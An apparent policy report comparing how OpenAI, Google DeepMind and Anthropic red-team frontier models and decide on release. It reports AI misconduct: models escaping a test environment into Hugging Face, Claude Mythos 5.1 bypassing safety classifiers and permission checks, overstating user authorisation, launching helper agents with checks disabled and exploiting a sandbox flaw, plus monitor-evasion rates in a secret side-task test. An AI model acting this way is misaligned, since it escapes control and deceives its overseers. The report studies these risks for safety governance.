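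After reading both reports, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger ones. It tries to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. So if a red team broke the safeguards of a High model, the release would stop only if the chief executive judged the remaining risk too great or the board intervened.

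*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, found the second version clearer than the first about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. But the critic objected that OpenAI had not specified how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair from an outsider's point of view, because OpenAI must set a level of effectiveness for each safeguard but has not promised to publish that level before it runs the tests.

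The Frontier Governance Framework is stricter in some respects. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far below the scale of harm in the Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. But OpenAI still decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, and the framework's list of evidence again includes expert red-teaming only as an example.

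OpenAI has since given more attention to outside assessors. In September 2026 it published four areas it wants them to examine and seven principles for their work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The principles include that assessors give the company time to fix problems before publishing them.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first faced a possible Critical model in August 2026. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, an unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would expand its testing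 before any release, slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more limited pause. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to red-team and strengthen its research environments and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Some work on Astra continued under the new security rules, while many other jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

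Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether the new rules amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI was writing those rules as it went along. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1, 2026 that Astra had met the threshold, and the update had still not appeared. OpenAI has since released Astra to the public. The case shows that a capability finding can slow a leading developer down, at least for some weeks. It leaves open what OpenAI would do if a red team broke a finished product's safeguards shortly before launch.

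A second event exposed a gap in conditions that apply only at release. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model. No customer had access to it, so even a perfect red-team test before release would have come too late.

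OpenAI responded by moving some of its checks forward into training. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. OpenAI hopes that such documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies use, and is drafting a framework for them.

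OpenAI also wants limits that apply to the whole industry. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and promises concrete proposals for controlling the pace of development. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, but developers could pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

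The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It would give every developer a single number to report, whereas the Preparedness Framework relies on separate judgements about biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. But how well a model predicts text is only loosely related to how much it could help somebody make a weapon. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in December that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Even if developers agreed on a better measure, they would still need to agree on what counts as proof of adequate safeguards, which existing release conditions have not settled.

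### How Google DeepMind reaches a decision

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One of them covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

If Google DeepMind had trained the same laboratory troubleshooter, staff would assess its capabilities with "early warning evaluations" before the first external release. They would compare the results with an alert threshold set slightly below the critical level to allow for progress between assessments. If the model reached the alert threshold, they would work out how close it was to the critical level and plan a response. They might strengthen its safeguards, or raise the alert threshold if they judged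 the model was still far from dangerous.

Once a model has reached either kind of threshold for misuse, staff develop safeguards and test how well they hold up. The framework lists "automated evaluations, red teaming" as examples of these tests. Staff then estimate the remaining risk, taking into account the red-team results, the size of the release, the safeguards on other companies' models and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. For a critical capability level, staff must also write a safety case.

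Google DeepMind allows an external release only once "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. This is a real condition, since the function can refuse. However, it could still approve a model with a mediocre red-team result if reviewers decide that a small private release or a low rate of attempted misuse keeps the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective and that it weighs safety against innovation.

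The framework doesn't identify who sits on the governance function. Its one-paragraph section on governance refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, judged the April version an improvement, especially for its new thresholds and tighter security, but called the governance section "thin" and criticised the continued reliance on internal judgement. At OpenAI, by contrast, outsiders know that the chief executive is answerable for a release.

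A footnote allows Google DeepMind to skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. This exemption is useful because outside red-teamers can't test a model before its public release unless the company first gives them access.

### When a rival releases a comparable model

Should OpenAI have to keep its strict classifiers if a competitor posts the weights of a model that has almost no safeguards and can guide a novice through making a pathogen? Anyone planning an attack could download that model, so OpenAI's classifiers would prevent less harm than before, while still sometimes blocking legitimate biologists.

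Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area of capability once it has rigorously confirmed what a competitor has done. It must first judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

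The promise to remain more protective than the competitor is easy to keep if the competitor has almost no safeguards. The requirement not to increase overall risk is more important, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met. OpenAI's thresholds are broad, so two models can both be rated High even if one would be much more useful to an attacker. OpenAI would need to compare its model closely with the competitor's before concluding that weakening its own safeguards would do no harm.

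The framework also allows a similar result without formally lowering any requirement. In every ordinary review, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards, so it could conclude that a new OpenAI model adds little danger. The duty to acknowledge a change publicly would then apparently not apply.

Google DeepMind routinely makes this kind of comparison. If another company's model has reached the same threshold and has less effective safeguards, staff may conclude that releasing Google's model is less likely to add materially to the risk. They don't have to announce that they relied on this argument, nor do they have to keep Google's safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The framework lists the comparison among the factors for misuse, but not for the risks of automated AI research or of models acting against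 their developers' intentions. That difference makes sense because a would-be attacker can switch to a competitor's model, whereas one company's uncontrollable model doesn't make another's safer.

The argument for such clauses is that a developer should consider the harm its own release would add. If the information is already freely available, stricter safeguards inconvenience customers without protecting anyone. The argument against them is that they encourage the race to the bottom that Anthropic's first policy tried to avoid. An attacker who fails to jailbreak one company's model could then try another with equally weak safeguards. When Anthropic relies heavily on such a comparison, it needs approval from its board and trust. OpenAI's public acknowledgement is a weaker check, though it would tell outsiders that the company had lowered its requirements. Google DeepMind's framework requires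 neither this kind of approval nor a public acknowledgement.

### Comparisons across the industry

METR compared developers' written policies, looking for common elements such as full elicitation, a schedule for evaluations and some form of oversight. This method shows what a company has promised but not whether it keeps its promises. Promises about oversight could also be tentative. METR noted that in three leading policies, developers said they intended to explore mechanisms such as oversight by third parties or boards, possibly with outsiders helping to carry out evaluations.

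Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI were among the nine developers in METR's December 2025 comparison that stated conditions for halting a deployment. The conditions in their 2025 frameworks varied in precision. Meta would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack unless it could reduce the risk. Microsoft would pause development and deployment if it could not sufficiently mitigate a risk. Amazon would not deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, and listed expert red-teaming among its evaluation methods. xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects. Outsiders could check that figure more easily than a promise to keep risk acceptable, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would withstand an attacker who keeps rewording a request.

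None of the twelve policies came from a Chinese developer. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled deployment, while the framework calls for suspending development or deployment of a red one.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, looks at what companies have done as well as what they have written. For its AI Safety Index, it gathers evidence on each company and asks a panel of experts to assign grades. No company scored above C+ overall in either of the 2025 editions.

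The panel's evidence includes a table of the dangerous-capability tests that each company has reported. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that Anthropic's system card for two Claude models devoted 36 of its 122 pages to frontier risks and only two to external evaluations. For another developer, the only reported tests for deception were those by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. A short description can cover a great deal of work, but the public could learn little about outside testing even from a long report.

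In the November edition of its table, the Future of Life Institute extended the comparison to eight developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It credited Anthropic with running its final safety evaluations on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released. This matters because further training after a test can change how a model behaves. The same entry listed no internal or external evaluations of chemical risk, although Anthropic's threshold at the time covered chemical weapons.

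### Disputes over compliance

Google faced accusations in spring 2025 that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety documentation it had promised. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being open about its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) asked why Google had not published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Google replied on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but it had still not published one a week later.

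When Google did publish a safety report, an AI governance expert criticised it as meagre, according to Fortune. Google responded that it would release a fuller report once per model family. The expert worried that this could leave out versions fine-tuned for subjects such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. The complaint was about documentation, and Google maintained that it had done the testing, but the public could not check this without a timely report.

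Meta's card for Llama 4 drew similar criticism for its lack of detail. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, explaining that it was "not a frontier model". That label can matter because the Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, but covers other models only if they have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold or otherwise fall within its scope. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

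In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denied this, saying the team remained. The framework doesn't require a team of that name, but it depends on staff with enough time and standing to write an unwelcome report before a launch.

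## What the red team is asked to test

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted get direct access. Getting detailed help with a pathogen from Mythos shows testers what the model can do, whereas getting the same help from Fable means they have broken the protection that made a public release acceptable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) identifies which version testers used in each test.

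"Red-teaming" can refer to three kinds of test. Capability tests examine what the model could do without its safeguards. Safeguard tests check whether those safeguards hold against a realistic attacker. Behaviour tests check whether the model deceives people or does damage without being told to, and they don't require anyone to attack it. A developer that promises red-teaming without saying which kind it means commits itself to very little.

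### The capability question

Testers find out what a model could do without safeguards by using a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and therefore to test it without safety training. Anthropic also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as further training, expert prompting and software tools, and to leave some margin for improvements in the months after the test.

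A model may still refuse some requests after its refusal training is removed. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction of risky biology tasks. The company didn't think this changed its conclusions.

The red team tests whether the model can help somebody past an obstacle they could not otherwise overcome. A harmful answer is not in itself a bad result, because the testers have removed the safeguards that would have prevented it. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model, then rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of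 the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. Because there were so few raters and they disagreed so much, the scores are best treated as informed opinion.

The answer determines whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached it, so it applied the matching protections. The higher one covers models that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that the model fell short because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only experts would catch. The company reached the same conclusion about the next version in November.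 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but wanted to know what higher score would have changed the decision.

Cybersecurity tests produce firmer numbers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of crashes in an outdated version of Firefox and had it try to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The model wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so the result shows that the model is very good at one stage of an attack, but not that it could take over an ordinary user's computer.

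### The safeguards question

To test safeguards, the red team needs the product as customers will get it, with all protections switched on. In Fable 5.1, one program screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity and passes anything related to hacking to a second program, which helps determine whether to block it. If a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it on most interfaces.

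These classifiers fired consistently on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This holds only for people who don't get past the classifiers. An attacker might make a request harder to recognise after each failed attempt, which benchmark tasks don't do, so the conclusion also depends on adversarial testing. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and describes jailbreaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

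Testers are looking for jailbreaks that give an attacker useful help, so they need to know which kinds of help the safeguards are supposed to prevent. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it published a detailed list of the cyber harms that its classifiers should and should not stop, along with a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, so getting it to find one does not show a failure, but getting it to help attack critical infrastructure does.

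Developers can also change what they block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut these blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Red-team results from before the change are weak evidence about requests that the classifiers began allowing afterward.

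Under their policies, companies use the results of safeguard testing to decide whether a model with dangerous abilities can go on sale. These results can form part of OpenAI's Safeguards Report and are now evidence for Anthropic's Risk Reports. Even when safeguards are strong, the model's capabilities still need testing, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

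### The behaviour question

To test a model's own behaviour, testers use it much as customers and employees will, often giving it tools and permission to act. They may give it a long task, an instruction to say something false or an easy way around a restriction. Failures include lying about its work, hiding what it has done and exceeding its permissions.

Anthropic found some of this in Mythos 5.1. Monitoring of the company's internal use caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model acted this way to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. An outside partner also saw it exploit a flaw in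 its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low severity. A classifier that detects requests for weapons would not help with any of these cases.

Anthropic also tests whether a model could hide misconduct if it tried. In the LinuxArena test, a model has to complete a secret side task while another model monitors it. Mythos 5.1 escaped detection 22 percent of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9 percent with it on. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, escaped detection 15 percent of the time in both settings, but against a weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining the company's current oversight than Mythos Preview was when it was released.

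The results support the argument about misalignment in Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic separately considers whether its models are capable of strong covert action, how much harm to expect from the misbehaviour it knows about, and how likely it is to have missed something severe. In August 2026 it raised its overall assessment of this risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. How a model behaves matters even before customers have access, because staff already use it. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model can tell that it is being tested.

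### How Anthropic's policy sets the limits

Even with a clear question, testers need to know which harms to look for, what kind of attacker to imitate and which products to test. Each generation of Anthropic's policy has set these limits differently.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm domains | At least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks | The same weapons; automated AI research under separate rules; cyberattacks under study | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research |
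| Attacker | Groups without the resources of a state | People with realistic access and resources | Depends on the threshold, from one person with basic training to a well-funded team |
| Product surface | "All deployed modalities", including fine-tuning and released weights | "Generally accessible systems" | Product surfaces and stolen weights, in recommendations for the whole industry |
| Left to other policies | Misinformation, bias, toxicity and privacy | Persuasion and everyday misuse | Harms below the most severe |

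Cybersecurity has become less prominent in Anthropic's policy even as models have become better at it. In 2023, the policy required red-teamers to cover it. Version 2.2 instead listed it among abilities that needed more investigation, with tests either before or after deployment. The current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its weapons thresholds no longer mention radiological or nuclear weapons. Automated AI research differs from the other domains because the danger may come from the developer's own use of the model. Testers can measure how much research a model can do, but a red team may have no outside attacker to imitate.

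The assumed attacker is described mainly by skill, money, time and access. The first policy covered hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies, but excluded about ten groups with state-level resources or backing. For known weapons, Anthropic now considers individuals and small groups with basic technical training. For new weapons, its example is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers protect against users backed by the most powerful states and against malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive.

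Testers' skills can distort the result. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Experts may therefore get further with a model than novices would, but because they already know more, they may underrate how much it would teach a novice. Controlled comparisons between people with and without the model address this problem better than expert ratings do.

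A threat model that assumes attackers will fail without the right specialist may soon be out of date. In a defensive exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team had biological expertise and a specialist in using language models, but only two included experts in plant disease. Those two specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the three generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

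The 2023 policy specifically mentioned two product surfaces, released weights and fine-tuning (in which customers train the model further on their own data). Red-teaming of each had to find "no practically important catastrophic misuse". The later wording, "generally accessible systems", leaves out versions for employees and trusted customers. This is reasonable if other controls work for those versions, but the developer decides whom to trust, and therefore part of what the red team will test.

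Anthropic leaves lesser harms to its usage rules and separate research. The 2023 policy covered only catastrophes that a model causes directly, not those that arise from broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part. Anthropic left persuasion out of version 2.2 because it did not yet understand that ability well enough. These exclusions keep testers focused on the worst outcomes, but they also mean that harm spread thinly over millions of conversations may never trigger a release condition, even if the total is large.

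### Scope in two recent releases

Anthropic tests more than its scaling policy covers. Its thresholds for cyberattacks are in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but still depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can conduct operations on its own and develop new offensive methods. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be in Tier 1 but approaching Tier 2. It added safeguards to the public version because of the model's strong results.

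The same framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation. When Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, the model's score fell within the Tier 2 range. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had become too good for the test to distinguish between them and because the campaign's targets were simulated. The model also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic reports this alongside tests on child safety, mental health and political bias, none of which the scaling policy makes a condition of release.

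Anthropic also tested the model in several products. On its chat site, Anthropic's standing instructions to the model include safety guidance, which improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A test there can therefore make the model look safer than it is for a business that connects through the programming interface and writes its own instructions. Anthropic also tested agents that write code, control a computer or browse the web. These agents can encounter prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Vetting customers does not solve this problem, because the attacker may never have had an account and the user may be the victim.

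OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, also in September 2026, had a different scope. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold resembles Anthropic's Tier 2, but it is part of OpenAI's scaling policy, while Tier 2 is part of Anthropic's legal compliance. Outsiders have to look beyond the scaling policies to compare what the two companies test.

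For the release, OpenAI distinguished between cyber abuse by users and unauthorised actions by the model, which correspond to the safeguards and behaviour questions. Its defences against abuse combine trained refusals, classifiers and later checks that detect and disrupt threats. Before Astra, OpenAI had used intensive automated red-teaming on GPT-5.6 to find universal jailbreaks, then improved its classifiers to cover them better. For Astra, it put more work into the model's refusals.

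OpenAI also tested Astra for everyday harms, including with agents asked to help with fraud or plan violent attacks, and with conversations that were dangerous only in context, with no openly harmful request. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests. These comparisons are useful to customers choosing between the two models, but improving on an older model does not show that Astra would withstand a determined attacker.

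### A chat model that customers can retrain

Suppose a model passes intensive red-teaming in chat, and the developer then lets customers fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can weaken or remove the refusals that the testers relied on, so the developer can infer little from the chat result about the customised versions, even though they started from the same weights.

Anthropic's first policy explicitly required the red team to use the fine-tuning service too. Anthropic warned that a dangerous model might be unable to pass if customers could fine-tune it without moderation. The phrase "generally accessible systems" is less explicit, but a footnote in version 2.2 repeats the warning for "untrusted users". If Anthropic offered fine-tuning only to a few trusted customers, the red-teaming requirement would not apply to the service, but the rules on trusted users would.

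A hosted fine-tuning service can still have protections. For its less dangerous models, Anthropic's 2023 policy called for filtering customers' training data and automatically testing whether the model's safety training had deteriorated. Classifiers that run separately from the model can also keep working when its refusals weaken. A red team therefore needs to test the whole service, from the data a customer submits to the answers the customised model gives. Finding one customised model safe is not enough, because the next customer will submit different data.

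### A version for vetted biologists

A biologist who studies dangerous viruses may need help that Fable refuses to give. Anthropic anticipated this in its 2023 policy, with the example of a small group of vetted cancer researchers who might use potentially harmful biology capabilities under strict security. Mythos 5.1 is available on similar terms through a verification programme for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes that programme and its cybersecurity counterpart as "recently expanded".

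This version has looser safeguards for approved users, so its answering a question about a virus is not in itself a failure. It is more useful for the red team to test whether an unsuitable applicant can get approved, whether someone else can use an approved account, and whether monitoring detects work outside the approved purpose. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly required a combination of vetting, access controls, monitoring, records and incident plans that gave the same level of assurance as the ordinary safeguards.

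How demanding that test should be depends on the size of the group. Staff may know every member of a group of twenty researchers. With thousands of organisations, each with its own employees and passwords, the company has to rely on routine checks, and the version starts to resemble a public product. The term "generally accessible" sets no obvious cut-off between these cases, so a policy that excludes trusted users from red-teaming should also specify when a programme has grown too large for the exclusion.

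### Two models that pass separately

A harmful project may consist mostly of steps that look harmless. Someone could use a capable model for difficult but legitimate technical work, and a less capable model with fewer restrictions for the part that reveals the purpose. Both models could pass red-teaming when tested separately, because the first never receives an openly dangerous request and the second cannot complete the project alone.

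Release conditions are poorly suited to this case because they usually apply to one developer's product at a time. Anthropic raised a related difficulty in 2023, warning that the capabilities of many models working together could be hard to predict. The criterion in version 2.2 of its policy was how much a system added "relative to other available tools", which can be read in two ways. Testers may treat other models only as alternatives to the new one and conclude that it adds little, or they may let participants use the models together and measure what the combination makes possible.

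The second reading is better for this purpose, and developers could apply it in controlled trials. Both groups of participants would have the tools that attackers can already get, and one group would also have the new model. Any difference in their success would include the effect of combining the model with those tools. Such a trial would be expensive, and its result would become outdated as new models appeared, but it would more closely match what an attacker would do.

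Safeguards are harder to design when a dangerous project is split into harmless-looking steps. Anthropic's early block on nearly all biology made its model less likely to contribute such steps, but it also blocked a great deal of legitimate research. Monitoring an account over time can reveal a pattern that no single request shows, if the attacker does enough of the work on one service. A red team at a single company cannot establish how well monitoring works when part of the project takes place elsewhere.

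### An open-weight model with less knowledge of hacking

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the capability and safeguards questions become largely the same, because the people who download the model decide which protections to run.

A developer might try to protect such a model earlier, by leaving cyberattack material out of its training. The model might then score lower on a hacking test than it otherwise would have, but still far higher than the developer's previous model. Hacking draws heavily on general programming and reasoning skills, which a developer can't filter out without ruining the product.

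Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because no prompt can elicit a fact the model never learned. But people who have the weights can train the model on the missing material themselves, or supply it in documents when they run the model.

A red team testing such a model for an open release needs the weights, a budget for further training, and the documents and tools an attacker could get. It should measure how much money and time it takes to restore the missing ability. If restoring it costs a few hundred dollars, the filtering protects only against people who wouldn't have bothered anyway. If it takes months of specialist work, the filtering might exclude most of the attackers the developer is worried about. The score on the hacking test can't be used to tell which case applies, because it measures the model as the developer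 trained it, before anyone who downloads it has tried to improve its hacking.

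## Which releases have to wait for testing

A developer that red-teams a model shortly before selling it may already have used it internally for weeks. Policies differ on which uses have to wait for testing. The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

### The stages of deployment

Deployment means making a model available to the public, to chosen customers or to the developer's own staff. It usually happens in steps.

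During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and researchers run some of them to see how training is going. Internal deployment begins when staff start using a checkpoint for ordinary work such as writing code, often through agents that act with little supervision. The developer may then give access to selected partners, including vetted customers and outside testers. General release opens the model to anyone who accepts the terms. Afterwards the developer keeps changing the product, for example by connecting the model to web search or letting customers fine-tune it.

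| Stage | Who uses the model | What the policies require first |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Researchers and automated tests | At OpenAI, safeguards during development if the model reaches the Critical threshold |
| Internal deployment | Staff and the agents working for them | Access controls and monitoring under Anthropic's version 2; no fixed test under version 3 |
| Selected partners | Vetted customers and outside testers | Vetting, access controls and monitoring under Anthropic's version 2; Google DeepMind can skip its capability assessment if the risk is low |
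| General release | Anyone who accepts the terms | Red-teaming under Anthropic's version 2; adequate safeguards at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Later updates | Existing and new customers | Usually new tests or analysis only if the developer considers the change significant |

The firmest conditions apply to general release, which makes sense for dangers that grow with the number of users. If one person in a million would try to build a weapon, a model with 5,000 users at vetted companies will probably never reach such a person, but a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will reach many.

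At the partner stage, a developer can also exclude particular outside testers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Financial Times revealed this, and that a British member of parliament objected that the country could not lead on AI security if its institute could not test such models before release. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the release to wait for the institute.

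### Internal use under Anthropic's policy

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy let staff use a dangerous model that had not passed red-teaming, as long as the company controlled access and monitored use. Anthropic described this as matching the safeguards to the setting.

There are good reasons for the distinction. A company knows who its employees are, can record what they do and can dismiss them. The weapons threat that version 2 addressed came mainly from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and a company's own staff add little to that threat. Red-teamers also have to use a model to test it, which they couldn't do if all internal use had to wait for the results.

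But these reasons concern people who misuse a model. They are less reassuring about a model that does harm without being asked, because a model working as an agent inside the company may be able to change important code or influence how its successor is trained. In its current policy, Anthropic expects this kind of sabotage to be most relevant in the near term to systems that AI companies use heavily themselves.

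Anthropic's Risk Reports now cover any internal model that the company has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic makes this determination between reports, and no published analysis covers risks that high, it must publish one within 30 days. The next Risk Report must also explain how the company decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

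If staff start using a new model on March 1 and the company determines on March 20 that the model poses significantly greater risks of this kind, the analysis is due by April 19, seven weeks after staff began using it. The policy sets no deadline for the determination. The rule for internal models would not apply if the model were much better at helping to make biological weapons but no riskier in the other two respects. Anthropic has therefore committed to explain its riskiest internal deployments, usually after they have begun, but not to delay them until a red team has finished.

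### The case against testing only the final version

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues for earlier testing. Manufacturers in other industries crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, which works because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public before it has any customers.

METR gave three ways this could happen: thieves could steal the weights, an employee could use the model to cause a catastrophe, or the model could pursue goals its developers never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. Testing does little to prevent theft, whenever it is done. If it takes place after internal use has begun, it comes too late to prevent misuse by an employee, and it can miss misbehaviour that occurs during training or internal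 use.

The risk of theft also makes training harder to reverse than deployment. A company that discovers a problem can end the risk from customers or employees using a model by withdrawing their access, but somebody can still steal the weights while the company has them. METR compared this to research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before anyone has a product to sell.

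METR wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and, at the very least, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also called for better security, monitoring of internal use and public disclosure of how companies handle models they have not released. It considered testing before release probably necessary but not sufficient.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) renewed the argument with more emphasis on outside evaluators. Until recently, they had often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research pointed out that a misaligned model might do the most harm during internal deployment, perhaps by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model is running.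 Testing the model alone can't reveal a gap in the monitoring. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes the same point about tests run through external interfaces.

Apollo Research's remaining concern is that models can tell when they are being tested. Testing earlier doesn't solve this, since an early checkpoint might recognise a test too. Examining how a model behaves while staff use it for real work is more promising, because that work isn't a test.

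Some evaluators already red-team internal deployment. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin describes a red-teamer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining they were an evil Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment within the company. A tester in this position attacks the company's permissions and oversight, which a red team working on the public product would never encounter.

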